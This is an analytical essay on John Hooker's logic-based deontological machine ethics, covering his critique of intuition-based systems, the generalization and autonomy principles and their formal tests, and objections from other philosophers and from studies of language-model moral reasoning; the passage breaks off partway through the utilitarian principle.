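# John Hooker's logic-based ethics for machines

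## Why Hooker rejects moral intuition as a basis for machine ethics

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. Designers can take a machine's ethical standards from people, either by asking experts for verdicts on particular cases or by letting the machine learn from what ordinary people do. John Hooker, an operations researcher and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks neither method is adequate. He and his colleague Tae Wan Kim argue that ethical rules for machines follow from what makes a person's reasons for acting coherent. In their view, an action is wrong if someone cannot hold the reasons for it without contradicting himself, regardless of how anyone feels about it. This is a version of deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules or duties. Hooker and Kim write its tests in quantified modal logic, which they use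 to separate what an agent must believe from what the agent may reasonably believe.

Hooker has doctorates from Vanderbilt University (1974) and the University of Tennessee (1984), one in philosophy and the other in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decision problems. Most of the publications listed in Carnegie Mellon University's profile *John Hooker* are about optimization, but the list also includes philosophical papers from the 1970s, such as "A refutation of idealism" in *Kant-Studien*. He is now an emeritus professor at the university's Tepper School of Business, where he held chairs in both operations research and business ethics. Beginning in 2018, Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania wrote several papers with Hooker and Kim on value alignment, which means making an AI system act according to human values or sound ethical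 principles.

Hooker sets out the ethical theory behind all this work at length in *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), a book for a general audience. Its preface, extracted on O'Reilly's page for the book, presents ethics as "social infrastructure" that an organization needs in order to get anything done. The summary from the publisher, CRC Press, compares ethics with mathematics. Mathematicians establish results by proof techniques they all accept, such as induction and proof by contradiction, and Hooker wants consistency tests to do the same for ethical claims. His later book *Toward a Deductive Science of Ethics* returns to the comparison in a chapter called "Ethics as a Cousin of Mathematics".

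In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, a short essay of June 2018 that accompanied the book, Hooker insists on fixing ethical principles before looking at any specific issue and then sticking with them "even when we don't like the outcome". Many academic ethicists instead look for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They adjust their principles to fit firm intuitions about cases, and revise the intuitions to fit the principles, until the two agree. Hooker objects that people are very good at rationalizing (even terrorists justify what they do), so if principles can be adjusted to fit verdicts, each side of a dispute will adjust them differently. Gut feeling may seem enough to judge cheating on an exam, but it is less help in deciding which videos YouTube should take down or which asylum seekers a government should admit, because people feel equally sure of opposite answers.

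The analogy with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because ethicists do not agree about Hooker's tests the way mathematicians agree about induction. A defender of reflective equilibrium could also point out that mathematicians sometimes judge an axiom by the theorems it yields, which is similar to judging a moral principle by what it implies about particular cases. The case against intuition therefore has to rest on what goes wrong when people use it, and Hooker and Kim illustrate this with the best-developed example they could find.

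### The Andersons' system

That example is the work of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), write that nobody has done more than the Andersons to develop machine ethics. The Andersons first considered programming a machine to maximize net pleasure. It would multiply the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. They gave this up as a complete theory because it can require sacrificing one person for the good of many. They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several *prima facie* duties, each of which binds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross had no procedure for deciding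 which duty is stronger in a given case. He trusted the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, which he called the data of ethics.

The Andersons used machine learning to supply a procedure. In their medical work they took three duties from biomedical ethics: to avoid harming the patient (nonmaleficence), to promote the patient's welfare (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. They scored each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, and recorded which option ethicists judged to be right. A program then used inductive logic programming to search for a logical rule that reproduced those verdicts. For the kind of dilemma they chose, in which a patient rejects a recommended treatment, the scale allows 18 cases. The program learned from four and gave the ethicists' answer on the other 14. Its rule was that a health-care worker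 should challenge a patient's refusal only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or forfeit a large benefit.

Hooker and Kim examine a variant in which a machine reminds a patient to take medication. The medication would make the patient a little more comfortable; the patient refuses it, and no harm will follow either way. Should the machine notify a supervisor? In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, Hooker and Kim give the options these scores, which are their own illustrative values:

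- Notify: (0, 1, −2)
- Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

The Andersons accept the judgment of two biomedical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, that the machine should not notify, and their system searches for a rule that agrees with it. Everything the system learns therefore depends on the ethicists being right. Hooker and Kim doubt that notifying violates the patient's autonomy at all.

Hooker and Kim give several grounds for doubting that moral intuitions are reliable. Experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation sway people's intuitions. The Andersons can answer that they consult professionals, who have thought hard about ethics. Hooker and Kim reply that professionals do no better, but their evidence in 2018 was thin. They admit in a footnote that the survey they cite compares ethicists' conduct with their stated beliefs and does not test their intuitions.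 *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites better evidence, including two studies by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman of bias in philosophers' own moral judgments, one of them on the effect of the order in which philosophers read the cases. This bias is a real problem for anyone who wants to treat expert intuition as data. It is less clear that it extends to the Andersons' cases, since the experiments mostly use invented puzzles like the trolley problem, and a philosopher who wavers over those may still judge consistently when a patient refuses medication.

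Hooker and Kim also argue that relying on intuition undermines one motive for building autonomous vehicles, which is to remove fallible humans from driving, because it brings human fallibility back through the ethics module. The comparison is loose, since inattention at the wheel and bad moral judgment are different failings, and the argument adds little unless one already accepts that expert intuition is unreliable.

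A more serious problem is that a system that learns from agreed verdicts has nothing to learn from where experts disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions in those areas. They expect this restriction to matter little, because they predict in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that ethicists will reach consensus in many of the areas where such systems are likely to operate. Their test of *GenEth*, a later program that draws principles out of a dialogue with ethicists, gives this some support, since ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, about 88%. Hooker and Kim object that declining to choose is itself a choice. They are right about a machine already at work, because a care robot at the bedside must either act or do nothing when a disputed case comes up, and doing nothing may be the worst option. The objection has much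 less force against a designer who keeps machines out of a whole field until the experts agree.

### One manager and ten thousand stockholders

Hooker and Kim's most pointed example about scoring involves a company under attack in the media over a fraud. Its executives testify falsely against an innocent manager, she goes to prison, the media are satisfied and the share price rises. Suppose there is one stockholder, whose gain counts as 1 for beneficence. For the system to reject the plan, the autonomy score must be −2, which brings the total to −1. If there are 10,000 stockholders with the same gain each, beneficence comes to 10,000, and the autonomy score must be −10,001 to keep the total at −1. In general, with *n* beneficiaries the autonomy score must be −(*n* + 1). Yet the company does the same thing to the manager in every version, and it is hard to see why her autonomy should weigh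 five thousand times as much because more people own shares.

The Andersons have a good reply, which Hooker and Kim do not discuss. Their system compares two options' scores on each duty and checks whether the differences reach minimum levels learned from the ethicists' verdicts, whereas the example assumes that it adds the duties together. A rule based on these minimum levels can forbid any option that falls too far short on autonomy, however much good it does elsewhere. The medical rule already works this way, since it lets a fully autonomous refusal stand no matter how large the benefit the patient gives up. The Andersons could add that prison is a harm as well as a loss of autonomy, and that their method allows further duties, such as justice, which the false testimony plainly violates.

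So the −10,001 calculation does not refute the system as built, but Hooker and Kim's diagnosis that the system contains no adequate notion of autonomy still stands. The system represents autonomy as a number, with minimum levels that came from ethicists. If the ethicists had been willing to sacrifice the manager for a large enough number of people, the program would have learned to do the same, and nothing in it could have shown that they were wrong.

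### Learning values from behavior

Many designers have machines learn from people in general rather than from ethicists. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a system observes what people do and infers the preferences that would explain it. Kim and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that such learning cannot by itself produce ethical principles, because no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. For example, if few people are honest, it does not follow that dishonesty is right.

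The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay answered in the same style, and Microsoft shut it down. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) grant that adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid by closing its logical gap. But the premise is hard to defend. They call it self-defeating because people do not want to have all the values they observe in others.

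Choosing better people for a machine to learn from helps, but the choice itself requires ethical judgment. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians. They suggest that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. They make a similar point about the Moral Machine, a website that has gathered over 30 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its designers left race out of the scenarios, which kept one kind of prejudice out of the data, but this was an ethical decision that they could not have derived from the data.

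The same reasoning leaves the Andersons with two options, both of which have problems. If they treat expert intuition as merely good evidence of what is right, then checking how good it is requires some independent knowledge of what is right, and a designer who had that knowledge would not need the experts. If they instead follow Ross fully and hold that experts perceive moral properties directly, they avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is", but the designer must assume a mysterious kind of perception and still has no way to proceed when two experts perceive different things.

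Systems whose developers train them on written principles are in a better position. A principle such as "do not deceive users" is already an "ought", so reaching a verdict from it does not require deriving an "ought" from an "is". The 2019 paper accepts taking a machine's norms from principles its trainers hold as "one reasonable approach", provided that the trainers formulate those principles carefully and justify them. The is-ought argument therefore applies to where the principles came from. If a developer's only ground for a principle is that a survey found it popular, the developer has still derived an "ought" from an "is". The same problem can arise during training if the system learns what "deceive" covers by copying the habits of the people who label its examples.

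### The two premises

Hooker has to meet the same demand for justification. He rests the method on two premises, one about reason and one about action.

Hooker and Kim call the premise about reason the universality of reason. It holds that the validity of reasoning does not depend on who is doing it. Someone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must therefore take them to justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. This also introduces an "ought" into Hooker's own system, because a claim about what rationality requires of people is already normative. Hooker concedes in his essay that he may not know the premise to be true. He writes that science accepts it as a working hypothesis, and he assumes nothing more for ethics.

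Hooker seems to assume more than that others would be justified in acting the same way for the same reason. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) says that a person who lies because it is convenient thereby decides that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But a person can grant that others would be justified in doing something without deciding that they should do it. A chess player can see that her opponent has excellent reason to take her queen without choosing that he take it. Hooker needs the stronger claim because the contradictions he finds in wrongful conduct arise only if choosing for oneself amounts to choosing for everyone. The parallel with science does not establish that claim.

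The premise about action is that people act for reasons. A mosquito's bite or a hiccup has only a chemical and biological explanation. But when a man holds his breath to stop the hiccups, his behavior can be explained both by his nerves and muscles and by his reasons: hiccups are annoying, he has often heard that this works, and he may as well try. Hooker reserves the word "action" for behavior that can be explained in both ways. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain why the person did what he did. This requirement of coherence is the source of all Hooker's ethical tests, and it also leads him to claim that a truly autonomous machine must be an ethical one. Philosophers call the view a dual standpoint theory, after Kant's remark that reason has to take up a standpoint outside the world of appearances to think of itself as practical. Thomas Nagel, Christine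 Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami have developed modern versions.

Critics of the theory, including Dana Nelkin, object that it leaves the conflict between freedom and determinism unresolved. A brain scanner can detect a decision to move a finger seconds before the person is aware of deciding, and saying that the movement also had a reason doesn't answer the objection. Hooker largely agrees. He writes that his version resolves the problem, "or rather sidesteps it, well enough for the purposes of ethics", because ethics needs only a clear way to tell action from mere behavior. Kim and colleagues state that they will not try to convince readers that ethical principles can come from analyzing the logical structure of action, and they refer readers to the philosophical literature for that argument. Readers of the papers on machines therefore have to take the dual standpoint on trust.

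## Stating a machine's rule and testing whether it can be generalized

Hooker's method starts by writing out a machine's rule together with the reasons for it. Hooker and Kim argue that because people act for reasons, every decision to act has the form "if these reasons apply, do this." They call this conditional an action plan and write it C ⇒ A, where C lists the reasons and A is the action. The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons in C to justify doing A, not that C logically implies A. The reasons must be jointly sufficient, so that the agent would act whenever all of them hold. Each must also be necessary, so that without it the agent is no longer committed to acting.

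Programmers already write if-then instructions, so the format suits machines. At this stage Hooker and Kim treat the human who writes the rule, rather than the machine, as the agent with obligations. The tests apply to that person's reasons for giving the machine the instruction. Kim and colleagues accept that the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions must therefore consist of explicit rules. This excludes most neural networks as they stand, but Hooker suggests that the designer could include one by writing a plan of the form "if this network, trained in this way on these data, recommends the siren, use the siren", and working out what would happen if all ambulances obeyed the network. He concedes that this could be difficult, because networks are opaque. The plan also lacks what the method most needs, a reason for using the siren, because a network's recommendation is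 not a reason. Hooker makes the same point in a note, where he classes a network's output as a cause of a robot's behavior rather than a reason for it.

### The ambulance and its siren

Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren and lights on routine trips to save time. He writes a separate rule for each pair of locations and each hour of the day: if a patient needs non-emergency transport from X to Y between 9 and 10 am, and the siren would make the trip faster, use the siren and take route Z. Each rule would pass Hooker's test because it applies so rarely that other drivers would keep making way for sirens even if all ambulances followed it. Yet together the rules amount to using the siren on every routine trip, and if all ambulances did that, drivers would start to ignore sirens.

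Hooker and Kim close this loophole by requiring an action plan to be maximal, or as general as it can be while still truly describing the agent's reasoning. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. Every trip from X to Y at 9:30 that the siren would speed up is also a routine trip that the siren would speed up, but the reverse is not true. The narrow rules therefore don't count as action plans, and the designer has to test the general one.

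One finds the maximal plan by varying the circumstances and asking whether the agent would still act the same way. Hooker and Kim imagine a human ambulance driver who uses the siren because heavy traffic will make him late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it when late to pick up his children from day care, or has no particular reason to treat the two cases differently, then the boss is not part of his reason for using it. His maximal plan is to use the siren whenever it is really important to be on time, he will otherwise be late, and he can get away with it.

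### The formula and the stolen watch

The maximal plan then goes to the generalization principle: I must be able to believe rationally that my reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted as I do. Hooker derives it from the universality of reason. In the 2021 version, the plan of an agent *a* is generalizable if and only if

◇P[∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

The symbols have these meanings:

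- C(a) ∧ A(a): *a*'s reasons apply, and *a* takes the action.
- ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)): everyone has the same action plan.
- P: it is physically possible for everything in the brackets to be true together.
- ◇: *a* can rationally believe this. Its partner □S means that it is irrational to deny S, and ◇S is short for ¬□¬S, "it is not irrational to believe S".

The standard example is a theft. Someone sees watches on open display in a shop, notices that there are no guards or cameras, and takes one. His plan has two reasons and an action:

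- C₁(a): *a* would like to have an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): *a* can get away with stealing it.
- A₁(a): *a* steals it.

The plan mentions an "item" because it has to be maximal, and the fact that the item is a watch plays no part in the thief's reasoning. (A real thief would probably have more reasons, such as a belief that no employee will lose a job over it. Kim and colleagues leave these out for simplicity.) Putting the plan into the formula gives

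◇P[∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a)]

Kim and colleagues call this the plan's test proposition. The part beginning with ∀x describes a world where people steal whatever they want from shops if they can get away with it. In that world the thief would still want the watch, so C₁(a) would hold, but shops would put their watches under glass and install security systems, so he could no longer get away with stealing one and C₂(a) would be false. He cannot rationally believe that all the parts could be true together, so the test proposition is false and the theft is wrong. The test does not require predicting that other people will copy him. Without the final part of the formula, in which *a*'s reasons apply and *a* acts, the plan would pass, because everyone could go on intending to steal when it was safe and never get the chance.

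Kim and colleagues do not address a difficulty with P, which is that physical possibility is a very weak requirement. No law of physics makes shopkeepers buy cameras, so it is physically possible that everyone steals and one careless shop still leaves its watches out. Taken literally, then, the formula does not condemn the thief. Kim and colleagues do take P literally in another example from the same paper, where a driver brakes hard with a car close behind and they count a safe stop as possible "even if this is improbable". To condemn the thief, P has to mean something like "possible given how people would foreseeably react". That reading fits how Hooker uses the test, but he and his coauthors set no threshold for how likely the reaction has to be.

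### Who supplies the facts

The generalization principle determines which test proposition must be true for a plan to be ethical, and evidence determines whether it is true. For the watch, Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. For the ambulance, the proposition is that a siren would still speed up the trip if all ambulances used theirs all the time, which depends on whether most drivers would then ignore the sirens. Machine learning can help to gather and interpret such evidence, and it can also take account of people's expectations. If people expect different conduct from machines than from humans, the implied promises may also differ, and this can change which plans can be generalized. The method treats these expectations only as facts, so it does not derive an "ought" from an "is".

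To test whether a rule can be generalized, the system has to extrapolate from existing evidence to a world where everyone the rule applies to acts on it. Traffic data from cities where ambulances use their sirens properly, for example, contain little about how drivers would respond if all ambulances misused them. Extrapolating is easy in the siren and watch examples but harder in another of Hooker's examples, releasing online data to marketing firms. If every company did this, users might stop sharing information, or they might hardly notice. In such cases the ◇ makes the test easier to pass, because a plan fails only if it is irrational to believe that it could still work, and mixed evidence seldom makes a belief irrational.

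In *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a short position paper, Hooker (2024) proposes checking a machine's rules outside the machine itself. The machine runs on production rules, a long-established kind of if-then rule in AI. A separate "metasystem" works offline and determines whether each rule is ethical by evaluating its test proposition with the help of machine learning. It can also collect the test propositions and check them for logical consistency. An ambulance built this way would not have to evaluate, while driving, what would happen if every ambulance misused its siren. Hooker describes no working system of this kind.

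The paper also answers an objection about exceptions. Fritz McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, endorses an argument by the philosopher Thomas Powers that some principles a Kantian machine needs hold only in general. Reasoning with them requires nonmonotonic inference, in which new information can overturn a conclusion already drawn. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird concludes that it flies, then withdraws this on learning that it is a penguin. Hooker replies that the exceptions belong in the plan's reasons. His test judges the use of a siren only together with the reason for it, so using it in an emergency and using it to save time are separate plans with separate verdicts. The test proposition records only the outcome of a reasoning process, so it does not need a special logic to represent the process. This works for exceptions that the designer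 can write into the rule. But the metasystem still needs nonmonotonic reasoning to establish the facts, because further evidence could overturn its conclusion that drivers would ignore the sirens.

### Two lies and the choice of description

The test applies to the reasons for an act, so one lie can fail it while another passes. Someone who lies because it is convenient to deceive people needs them to believe him. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe such lies, and the reason for telling them would disappear. Hooker contrasts this with the employees in an Amsterdam office building who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank and her family were, although the family was hiding in that building. They lied to avoid tipping off the police. If everyone with this reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but the lie passes the test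 because the answers still would not reveal where anyone was hiding.

The verdict depends on how one describes the purpose of the lie. If the employees lied so that the police would believe them and leave, universal lying would defeat that purpose, because the police would disbelieve the answer and search the building. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) recounts how critics have raised this problem for Kant's own case of a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. Maximality supports Hooker's more general description only if the employees would have lied even knowing that the police would not believe them. They probably would have, since telling the truth was out of the question and silence might have looked suspicious. But this makes the rightness of the lie depend on a small detail of what the employees were thinking.

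Hooker and Kim admit that humans must identify the maximal plans, but maintain that the method calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact". This is plausible for many attempts to cheat. Singh discusses the "tailoring objection", in which someone adds an irrelevant detail so that a plan will pass: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." The maximality requirement rules this plan out, because John Doe would lie under any other name. It is less effective against a driver who really would misuse the siren only for his boss. The narrow plan is the one he actually has, and Hooker and Kim agree that a plan so narrow would generalize. They could answer that he must have a reason for singling out the boss, such as fear of losing his job, and that this reason applies to many more situations. That will often be right, but some people do have strange priorities, and it is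 odd that having them should allow a wrongdoer's plan to pass the test.

Maximality also doesn't restrict how the action is described, since the definition compares different reasons for the same A. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Taylor Olson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" may be a true description of a murder, and under that description the murder may pass the test. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgment, and Olson accepts that a formal system may not remove the need for intuition. If they are right, Hooker has not removed that need either, because anyone applying the formula must already have used judgment to describe the action.

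### From notation to proof

Kim and colleagues state that they "merely borrow logical notation". They define no deductive system (rules for deriving one formula from others) and no formal semantics (a specification of what makes a formula true), and they consider both unnecessary for their purpose. Users of the notation must still list the reasons and ask an exact question about them, but they cannot derive the wrongness of theft from the formula as a theorem. In 2018 Hooker and Kim proposed a next step, an "ethical blocks world", which is a simplified setting where every agent has precisely defined plans and ethical assessment is pure computation.

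Other researchers have since written Kant's universal law test, the ancestor of Hooker's principle, in logics that do support proofs. Singh added it to a logic of obligation in Isabelle/HOL, a program that constructs and checks proofs, in about 100 lines of code. A plan in Singh's system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and the system prohibits the plan if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted it. This follows Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant and is close to Hooker's test. Given the assumption that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it, Isabelle proves that lying is wrong and that joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. While coding the test, Singh also found that the logic becomes inconsistent if the circumstances already contain the act or the goal, as in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast".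 Singh had not found this problem in the philosophical literature.

Singh's version passed all eight tests of how well it matches Kantian ethics, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two. But Singh drew the tests partly from moral intuition, so Hooker could not accept them as evidence that the system is right. Olson's logic has rules for willing and causing, and it can be used to prove that false promises to repay money are wrong. The proof assumes that people believe promises only if nobody ever makes a false one. In practice, people keep relying on promises even though many are false, and Olson acknowledges that a better version would need to express "few" and "most".

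These programs show that a computer can do the deduction once someone has supplied the plan and the relevant facts. Singh calls translating real situations into plans an open problem, and Hooker and Kim leave this same step to humans.

### Refusing to help

McDonald objects that the generalization principle misses an important class of wrongs, such as a plan to ignore people in need. Kant granted that a world in which everyone did this could exist, but argued that nobody could rationally will to live in it. O'Neill calls this a volitional inconsistency, as opposed to the conceptual inconsistency of a plan that could not work if everyone adopted it. Hooker's formula tests only for possibility. If I don't help because helping would take up my leisure time, that reason still applies when everyone else is equally selfish, so the plan seems to pass.

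Olson's logic does rule out this plan. Karli plans never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if her plan were a universal law, nobody would help anybody. But everyone needs help to stay alive, at least in infancy or illness. So if Karli wills this law, she wills a world in which she is not alive. Willing anything requires being alive, so her will contradicts itself.

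The premise that everyone needs help is a fact, and Hooker could use it too. If nobody had ever helped anybody, Karli would not have survived to want leisure, and her plan would be impossible. McDonald's objection therefore fails in the case of a total refusal to help, but it succeeds for more ordinary selfishness, such as never helping strangers when it is inconvenient. Parents would still raise children and doctors would still treat patients for pay, so neither Olson's proof nor Hooker's formula yields a contradiction. Hooker has to rely on his utilitarian principle to condemn this selfishness.

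### Judging what is rational to believe

McDonald also doubts that machines can apply the test at all. A machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand what people take to justify their actions, and imagine a world in which everyone adopts the same plan. Writing in early 2022, he thought this went far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at. The objection doesn't apply when programmers do the testing, but it does apply to the metasystem and to the fully autonomous machine Hooker describes, which would have to carry out such thought experiments itself.

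Language models have since made much of this objection outdated. A current model can easily explain what drivers would do if every ambulance used its siren on routine trips, the kind of imagining McDonald had in mind. How well models do at ethical reasoning more generally depends on the test. Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had 53 experts in moral philosophy write over 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, and found leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, lacking. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that an open-ended answer need not include everything the model can identify as relevant. When they had three leading models write criteria for 100 of the scenarios, as the experts had done, the models covered 84 to 89% of what the experts had included. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72%.

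This is good evidence that models can identify the relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they could apply Hooker's test, which requires reasoning from a single plan to a contradiction. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' criteria, so listing considerations probably takes little reasoning.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) includes a more direct experiment. Language-model agents shared a fishery for twelve simulated months, and the experimenters told each agent to consider that the others might take as much as it did. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the stock from running out, but they also did so without the instruction, so their success does not show that thinking about universal adoption made a difference.

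The fishery also tests a different idea of universalization from Hooker's. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) explains that psychologists use the word for asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" and judging whether things would go well or badly. Hooker asks whether the agent's reasons would still apply if everyone acted that way. Things would go badly if nobody helped strangers, but a selfish person's reasons for not helping would still apply. A model that had learned the psychologists' version could therefore reach a sensible verdict by applying the wrong test.

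The harder part of McDonald's objection is the word "rational". Hooker does not specify how much evidence makes a belief irrational to deny, so there is no agreed standard for checking a model's answer. His division between principles and facts helps somewhat, because the model has to predict what shopkeepers and drivers would do rather than give a moral verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, and answers to factual questions may be less affected by such details. This advantage disappears if the designer also asks the model to choose the maximal plan, because the model would then select the morally relevant description using habits of judgment learned from human writing. Hooker wanted to keep a machine's ethics from resting on those habits.

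## Testing a rule against other people's plans and welfare

An agent applies the generalization principle by imagining that everyone adopts the same plan. This leaves out people with different plans, who may be the ones harmed. Hooker therefore adds an autonomy principle, which forbids an agent from adopting a plan if it is rationally constrained to believe that the plan interferes with another agent's ethical action plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Murder, enslavement and serious injury are extreme violations because they prevent the victim from doing most of what she had planned.

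Kim and colleagues derive this from the universality of reason. Suppose Ann stops Ben from doing something he has decided to do. Ben could conceivably have the same reasons for stopping Ann. If those reasons justify her interference, they also justify his, so by acting on them she endorses his stopping her. She is then deciding not to do what she has decided to do, which is a contradiction. Hooker and Kim give a slightly different version, in which each agent legislates for all agents, so the rules of all agents together are rational only if none of them interferes with another.

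Both versions need the doubtful premise that choosing for oneself amounts to choosing for everyone. Even with that premise, Ann can add a condition to her own plans, "unless someone has the reasons I had for stopping Ben", and go on stopping Ben without contradicting herself. The argument therefore shows only that she cannot interfere with others while insisting on immunity for herself, not that she must leave Ben alone.

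### When two plans conflict

Suppose agent *a* has the plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) and agent *b* has the plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b). In the 2021 paper, *a*'s plan is consistent with *b*'s when

◇P[A(a) ∧ A′(b)] ∨ ¬□P[C(a) ∧ C′(b)]

The formula is true if either half is true. The left half is true if *a* can rationally believe that both actions could take place. The right half is true if *a* can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together, because then the plans would never conflict.

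Under the right half, some coercion does not violate autonomy. Suppose *b* wants to catch a bus across the street and has decided to cross if no cars are coming. *b* does not notice an approaching car, and *a* pulls *b* out of its path. Crossing and preventing the crossing cannot both take place, so the left half is false. But *a*'s reasons include "cars are approaching" and *b*'s include "no cars are approaching". These cannot both be true, so *a* has not violated *b*'s autonomy. If the street is empty and *a* pulls *b* back anyway, both sets of reasons apply and *a* violates *b*'s autonomy.

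This verdict depends on the condition in *b*'s plan. If it was "I can see no cars", *b* could miss a car that is there, so both sets of reasons could apply and the rescue would be a violation. Most people would mean "no cars are coming", because that is what they are checking when they look.

Comparing plans two at a time fails to condemn someone who throws a bomb into a crowd. He can rationally believe of each person that this one will escape, so there is nobody in particular whose plans he must expect to ruin. Hooker and Kim deal with this through a principle of joint autonomy, which compares a plan with a whole set of other people's plans. An agent *a* violates the joint autonomy of agents *a*₁ to *a*ₙ if

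□P[C(a) ∧ C₁(a₁) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(aₙ)] ∧ □[A(a) ↪ ¬(A₁(a₁) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(aₙ))]

In words, *a* cannot rationally deny that everyone's reasons could apply at once, or that *a*'s action would stop the others from all carrying out their plans. Kim and colleagues add that the others' plans must be consistent with one another. The hooked arrow means "interferes with", in one direction only. Pulling someone off the street interferes with her crossing, but her crossing does not interfere with the pulling.

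### Consent, wrongdoing and a circular definition

Hooker and his coauthors treat informed consent as a change to the plan of the person who gives it. In Hooker's example, a patient who hopes to travel next month signs a release for surgery by a robot, knowing that complications are possible. Her plan is now to travel if there are no complications. If complications keep her at home, the robot has not interfered with that plan. Hooker requires that giving consent itself be a coherent action plan. Hooker and Kim also require that the person understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives.

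Stopping wrongdoing does not violate autonomy, because Hooker holds that an unethical plan lacks coherent reasons and so is not really an action plan. His interference principle allows coercion that prevents only unethical behavior. A robot may grab your arm as you try to steal a phone, but it may not lock you in a closet to keep you from falsifying your tax return, because that would also prevent you from doing many ethical things.

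The autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, so anyone applying it must already know which plans are ethical. Kim and colleagues define unethical plans recursively. A plan is unethical if it violates the generalization or utility principle, or if it interferes with a plan that violates neither, "and so on recursively". This works when one of two conflicting plans fails the generalization or utility test, as a mugger's does. If both plans pass but cannot both be carried out, each is ethical only if the other is not, and the recursion cannot settle which one is. The definition is also circular, because the utility principle compares only plans that respect autonomy, while respect for autonomy depends on which plans satisfy the utility principle. A programmer would need a starting point, which the papers on machines do not provide, though they refer readers to *Taking Ethics Seriously*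 for further complications.

### The patient who refuses her medication

Hooker and Kim use the autonomy principle to reconsider the medication case, in which the Andersons' experts held that a machine should not tell a supervisor about a patient's refusal. The patient's wish to keep her refusal secret is not an action plan. She may plan not to tell the supervisor herself, but she can carry out that plan whatever the machine does, so notifying the supervisor does not violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim assume that notifying can be generalized and that it produces more expected utility, because the medicine would make her more comfortable. On these assumptions, the machine should notify the supervisor, contrary to the experts' answer.

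The answer changes if notifying restricts what the patient can do. In Hooker's version, the medicine prevents disorientation, and the staff confine disoriented patients to the building because the streets outside are busy. If the patient plans to go out anyway and has a coherent reason for taking the risk, a rule of always notifying violates her autonomy. The remedy is to ask patients for consent when they enter the home, and to change the rule so that it requires notification when the patient has agreed to it and has not taken the medicine. A patient who agreed can rationally plan to go out only if she has taken the medicine, and the rule does not apply to a patient who never agreed. The reasons for notifying therefore cannot apply at the same time as the patient's reasons for going out.

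The distinction between a wish and a plan is less firm than Hooker and Kim suggest. People plan to do things secretly, such as organizing a surprise party. If the patient's plan is "to refuse the medicine without the supervisor learning of it", notifying the supervisor ruins the plan. Hooker and Kim could reply that what the supervisor learns is not part of the patient's action, but they have no rule for where an action ends. Their assumption about generalization can also be challenged, because if every care machine reported every refusal, patients might hide their pills instead of refusing them, and the staff would learn nothing from the reports.

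### Choosing the most useful plan

The utilitarian principle applies to plans that have passed the other two tests. A plan satisfies it if

◇∀B[E(B) → U(A) ≥ U(B)]

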